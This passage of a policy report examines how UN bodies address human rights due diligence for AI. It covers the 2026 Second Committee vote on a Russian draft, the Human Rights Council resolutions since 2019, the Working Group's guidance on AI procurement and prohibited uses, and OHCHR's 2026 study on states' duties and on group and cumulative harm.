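Governments can also put questions to the Panel directly. Under the founding resolution, the Panel updates the Assembly up to twice a year. Its co-chairs have also briefed delegates at an informal meeting, according to a UN transcript. A delegation that cares about due diligence could use these meetings to ask what evidence the Panel has on companies' assessments of their own products.

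### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development work, held an unusually close vote on the new bodies. It approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and the same totals for and against.

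The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and also covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Kommersant reports that one of its 13 paragraphs contains a sentence requiring respect for human rights and freedoms, as well as their protection and promotion, at every stage of an AI system's life.

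That sentence is almost identical to one in paragraph 5 of the Assembly's earlier US-led AI resolution, just before the call to stop using unlawful systems. On its own, the sentence does not specify who has to respect these rights or how. A government can vote for it without accepting that companies should carry out due diligence, and its inclusion in a text with these sponsors suggests that it requires little.

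The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the review of the Compact) before substantive discussions had taken place there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its concerns as mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus.

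Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations, and accused Western governments of trying to delay important decisions. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue, a problem that stems from the decision to rely on existing resources.

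EconoTimes counts 12 recorded votes among the 13 texts the committee approved that session. But a text on international trade passed by 134 to 3 and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3, so the wider breakdown of consensus does not fully explain the narrow result on AI. That result also contrasts with the 174 votes a year earlier for resolution 80/215, which calls for due diligence. Many governments that accept that call were unwilling to support a Russian text on the new AI bodies.

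The plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026. If governments vote as they did in committee, it will pass.

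## Human Rights Council resolutions and the studies they commissioned

Since 2019 the Human Rights Council has adopted four resolutions on new and emerging digital technologies, all led by the Republic of Korea. Their wording on companies is mild, and the first two do not mention AI. The studies the Council commissioned in them matter more because they detail who should carry out due diligence, when, and what people can do if an AI system harms them.

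### The resolutions from 2019 to 2023

| Resolution | How the Council adopted it | What it ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41/11, July 2019 | Without a vote | A report by the Council's Advisory Committee; a panel discussion | Report in 2021 |
| 47/23, July 2021 | 44 votes to 0, with 3 abstentions | Expert consultations on technology companies and on technical standards | OHCHR reports in 2022 and 2023 |
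| 53/29, July 2023 | Without a vote | A survey of the UN's human rights work on digital technologies; a further report on technology companies, including AI | OHCHR reports in 2024 and 2025 |
| 59/11, July 2025 | Without a vote | Coordination meetings; an analytical study; a multi-stakeholder meeting | OHCHR report in June 2026 |

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019) mentions the Guiding Principles only in its preamble and does not mention due diligence. The Council wanted to learn about the subject before recommending anything. According to Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), the resulting Advisory Committee report mapped the technologies' effects, outlined good practice and called for a systematic review of the UN's own work.

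Two years later, in a resolution with the same title, the UN Human Rights Council (2021) encouraged companies, "including technology companies", to implement the Guiding Principles, and mentioned due diligence in the same clause. That clause, too, is in the preamble. In the operative part, the Council turned to the UN's own staff, inviting OHCHR to help companies develop and apply due diligence processes. China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained, but Cuba, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, so the abstentions are hard to read as the position of a wider bloc.

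AI first appears in the series in July 2023. In paragraph 3 of resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council (2023) lists what needs "particular attention" across the life cycle of AI systems, including impact assessments, due diligence, effective remedies, and auditing training data for bias. Such an audit could expose a flaw in a hiring model, for example, before any employer buys it. But the Council only "highlights the importance" of these measures and does not specify who should exercise due diligence. Five months later, the General Assembly used the stronger "calls upon" and at least named states and, where applicable, other stakeholders.

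In the preamble of the 2023 text, the Council went further by stressing that some applications of AI present an "unacceptable risk to human rights", although it did not name any.

### What the Council asked for in 2025

By 2025 the sponsors worried that the UN had too many separate discussions on technology. Korea's delegate, Yun Seong Deok, complained of poor coordination, overlaps, contradictions and insufficient implementation, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025). OHCHR had already finished its survey of the UN's work. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints that survey for student delegates.

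In resolution 59/11, the Council therefore called for regular meetings between the UN's human rights mechanisms and the other UN entities that work on digital technology. It also ordered an analytical study to build on the survey and a meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society could share good practice and discuss how to improve implementation. The cost was $107,200, and Germany praised the sponsors for keeping it low.

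The Council had asked for practical guidance for both states and companies. Yun said the study would clarify states' obligations and companies' responsibilities across the life cycle of technologies. *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also mentions both and reports that the resolution had more than 60 co-sponsors.

Chile welcomed the reaffirmation of the Guiding Principles and said that companies had a central role in building human rights protection into technology "by design and by default". Czechia was pleased that the Council had repeated the Assembly's December 2023 call to refrain from using AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also welcomed the mention of a human rights-based approach, "at least in the preamble", which suggests that it had wanted the mention in an operative paragraph.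 Brazil wanted countries to discuss regulation within the UN and was particularly concerned about disinformation and elections. Japan spoke of balancing innovation with human rights.

China joined the consensus but had reservations. Its delegate, Song Changqing, said that paragraph 8, on the multi-stakeholder meeting, did not clearly reflect the Council's rules on NGO participation. He also objected to language on which states had not reached consensus, but did not identify it. Earlier that morning, China had refused to join the consensus on a resolution about civil society, which it thought overemphasised civil society's rights and neglected its obligations. China's milder response to the technology resolution suggests that it did not strongly oppose the language on companies.

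The UN Human Rights Council adopted *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote in July, but this agreement was easier to reach than one in the General Assembly. According to C-Fam, the United States, Argentina and Paraguay were the three opponents of the Assembly's digital technologies text that November. None of them had a seat on the Council in July, so they could not have voted against its resolution.

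### Guidance for companies that develop AI

OHCHR first reported on technology companies in 2022, after a consultation that the Council had requested. Its 2025 report extends this work to AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*, the 2025 report covers how states and the companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the Guiding Principles.

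A developer has the most control during design. If the developer of the hiring model waits until just before launch to assess it, it has already chosen the training data. If it waits for complaints, its customers will already have rejected applicants. As in any other industry, a developer that contributes to harm should help to remedy it.

Translating this into engineering practice is still at an early stage. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), OHCHR's B-Tech project, which works on human rights in the technology sector, and the consultancy BSR launched joint work on 8 July 2026 to embed due diligence in the design of AI products. Before then, a developer would probably have had difficulty finding established UN guidance on which tests to run.

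### Guidance for those who buy and use AI

Most organisations that use AI do not build it. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, covers governments and companies in this position. It draws on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations.

The Working Group sees the purchase of an AI system as the best time for governments to prevent harm. A ministry can still refuse to sign at that point, and it can make human rights requirements part of the contract. Chile has standard tender terms that ask suppliers for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias. The Working Group warns that officials often lack the expertise to question what vendors tell them.

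The stakes can be higher when a public body uses an automated system than when a business does, because people cannot switch to another welfare provider. A cash transfer programme in Nigeria during the pandemic used automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which may have excluded people who needed the money. The Dutch government set up a public register of algorithms in 2022, after its experience with a system for detecting benefit fraud. The Working Group supports such registers but wants private companies to disclose their systems too, and to explain them in ways people can understand.

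The Working Group recommends that a company buying AI first find out which systems it and its business partners already use. The company should then examine the data behind each system, test for bias, introduce the system gradually and keep reviewing it. Its tenders should require human rights due diligence and documentation that makes the system explainable. Where the risk to people is high, the Working Group thinks algorithmic transparency should take precedence over trade secrets. A small retailer has little power to insist on this with a large developer, so the Working Group recommends that companies with the same supplier act together.

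Some companies still try to pass responsibility to others. Spain's football league was fined for allegedly failing to carry out a data protection assessment before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. It disputed the fine, saying it was not responsible for processing the data. Even if that is true, the league could still have a responsibility to act under the Guiding Principles, which require action from companies directly linked to a harm.

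On remedy, the Working Group wants people to know before an organisation uses AI on them and when the system affects their rights. Companies should offer a complaints procedure, and participants in the consultations repeatedly suggested that users should be able to request a human review. States should go further and shift the burden of proof to companies and public authorities, which would take legislation. In the hiring example, the retail chain would then have to show that its model had not discriminated. This could change the outcome of a case, since the applicant does not have the chain's data.

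Other recommendations are less convincing. The Working Group wants companies to request people's consent before deploying AI systems, but a job applicant who must consent in order to apply has little choice. Its examples of good practice, such as H&M's checklist for AI projects and Accenture's complaints procedure, describe what companies have set up but give no figures on harm prevented. The Working Group also concentrates on "narrow AI", which performs specific tasks, so a company that uses one general-purpose model to rank applicants, answer customers and monitor staff gets little advice on how to assess these uses together.

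### Uses that the Working Group would prohibit

The Working Group considers some systems "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", including remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. It asks the international community to urgently agree on prohibitions, and also recommends that each state prohibit the deployment of AI that cannot comply with human rights standards.

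This is far more useful to a legislator than the General Assembly's call to stop using systems that are "impossible" to operate lawfully, because it names specific practices, though it leaves their definitions open. "Predictive policing" could mean software that singles out individuals as future offenders or a map of where burglaries are likely, and the case for banning the first is much stronger.

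The Working Group overstates its case when it claims that current legislation sets no absolute limits, since it acknowledges elsewhere that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems. Its criticism that the Act allows companies to export banned systems is stronger. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, concludes from the report's findings that legislators need to be far more decisive. He is a specialist in public procurement whose book the Working Group cites, so his support is informed but not wholly independent.

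### The 2026 report on states' due diligence

On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published the study on AI that the Council had requested in resolution 59/11, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The study deals mainly with governments, whose due diligence had received less attention than that of companies.

García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* sets out the legal argument. States had duties of due diligence long before the Guiding Principles. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted into the United States, and in the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. OHCHR combines this tradition with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' May 2025 advisory opinion on the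 climate emergency, which set out an "enhanced" standard of due diligence, and concludes that a state must act on harm it knows or ought to know about. Because researchers have documented algorithmic bias, governments cannot credibly claim to be unaware of it.

Applying the climate advisory opinion to AI is open to challenge. The opinion did not concern AI, the court's authority is regional, and greenhouse gas emissions are easier to measure than discrimination. The older rule about foreseeable harm is a better basis. It clearly applies to a welfare ministry that buys a type of AI system known to discriminate and does not test it.

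According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, governments should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use, with affected communities taking part. They should also close gaps in procurement rules through contractual safeguards and oversight. People should be able to contest a decision made with AI, have a human review it and obtain an effective remedy.

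In high-risk areas, OHCHR applies the precautionary principle, under which a government need not wait for full proof of harm before acting. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of a system for policing, border control, migration or welfare, due diligence may require it not to use the system. This limit is conditional, unlike the Working Group's list, and the government that wants the system would usually judge for itself whether the risks are manageable.

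The report includes military uses among these high-risk areas, while the Assembly's AI resolution and the Compact both exclude the military domain. Under the report, an army that uses AI to select targets would have to assess the system's effects on human rights, including the right to life. These safeguards will be harder to apply to an army than to a welfare office, since armed forces have reasons to keep their systems secret from the public and outside auditors.

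### Harm to groups and cumulative harm

OHCHR maintains that due diligence has to detect collective, group-based and cumulative harm as well as individual harm. The hiring example, which uses invented figures, shows why this is right.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply for jobs, and the model rejects 600 of the women and 500 of the men. If it would have rejected both groups at the same rate without bias, 100 women lost an interview because of bias, but nobody can tell which 100. Each rejected woman can show only a one-in-six chance that bias made the difference. A court that requires her to show this was more likely than not would dismiss her claim if she had no other evidence, even though the harm to women as a group is clear.

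Suppose ten retailers each reject 60 per cent of women. If their decisions were independent, a woman who applied to all ten would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of being rejected by every one. If they all used the same model and cut-off, and the model gave her the same score each time, the chance would be 60 per cent. Each retailer's audit would show the same gap between men and women, but none would show that the model was excluding some women from the whole sector.

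Existing standards deal with part of this. Under the Guiding Principles, the number of people affected is one measure of severity, and the Working Group had told companies to identify groups at heightened risk. A competent company should therefore find the gap between men and women. The cumulative effect is harder to address because, under the Guiding Principles, each company examines its own activities and business relationships. Somebody has to look across companies, and a regulator or the developer is better placed to do that than any single employer.

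OHCHR's proposals are better suited to group harm than to cumulative harm. Continuous assessment can detect a disparity that appears after launch, and an independent auditor can measure it if the auditor has data on sex, ethnicity or disability, though collecting such data creates a privacy risk. Public registers could show how many organisations rely on the same model, but the registers CADE describes cover public-sector systems and would not include the ten retailers. The Working Group had recommended compulsory registration for private users as well, which would work better for this purpose.

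The right to contest a decision and the right to human review have a similar weakness, because both normally apply to one case at a time. A reviewer who sees only one application with an employment gap may find its rejection reasonable. Group claims or an order to reopen all the rejections would address the harm better.

In their lists of the recommendations, neither CADE nor the Padova centre mentions how large a disparity has to be before a government must act, how often the government should repeat an assessment, or which authority should add up effects across companies. García Salamanca points to the more basic gap that OHCHR proposes no binding mechanism for states that lack the will or technical capacity to carry out the assessments, and instead invites them to use its advisory services.

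### Companies in the 2026 report, and a further resolution

The sponsors had described a study of both states and companies, but OHCHR treats companies mostly as something for governments to regulate. It wants states to supervise developers, users of AI, data brokers and infrastructure providers through a mix of rules and incentives. In higher-risk settings, it wants states to give regulators powers to investigate and to require audits. All ten recommendations in the Padova centre's list are addressed to states.

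The imbalance is understandable, since OHCHR had covered technology companies a year earlier and regulators, unlike a UN report, can compel companies to act. But it leaves companies with separate documents for developers and buyers, although the Council had wanted clear guidance in one place. The division is especially awkward for a firm that adapts another company's model and sells the result, because the firm is both a developer and a buyer.

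In 2026 the Council also adopted a resolution on freedom of expression. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*, it includes a provision on companies' products and business practices respecting internationally recognised human rights standards. The provision describes a result for companies to achieve, whereas due diligence is a process for achieving it. The Council also commissioned an OHCHR study of threats to freedom of expression, including the misuse of AI, for its 67th session, probably in early 2028.

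The Korean-led resolution has come up every two years, so governments are likely to negotiate the next one in 2027. They could then make their own recommendation based on OHCHR's findings on cumulative harm, and specify whether it applies to companies.
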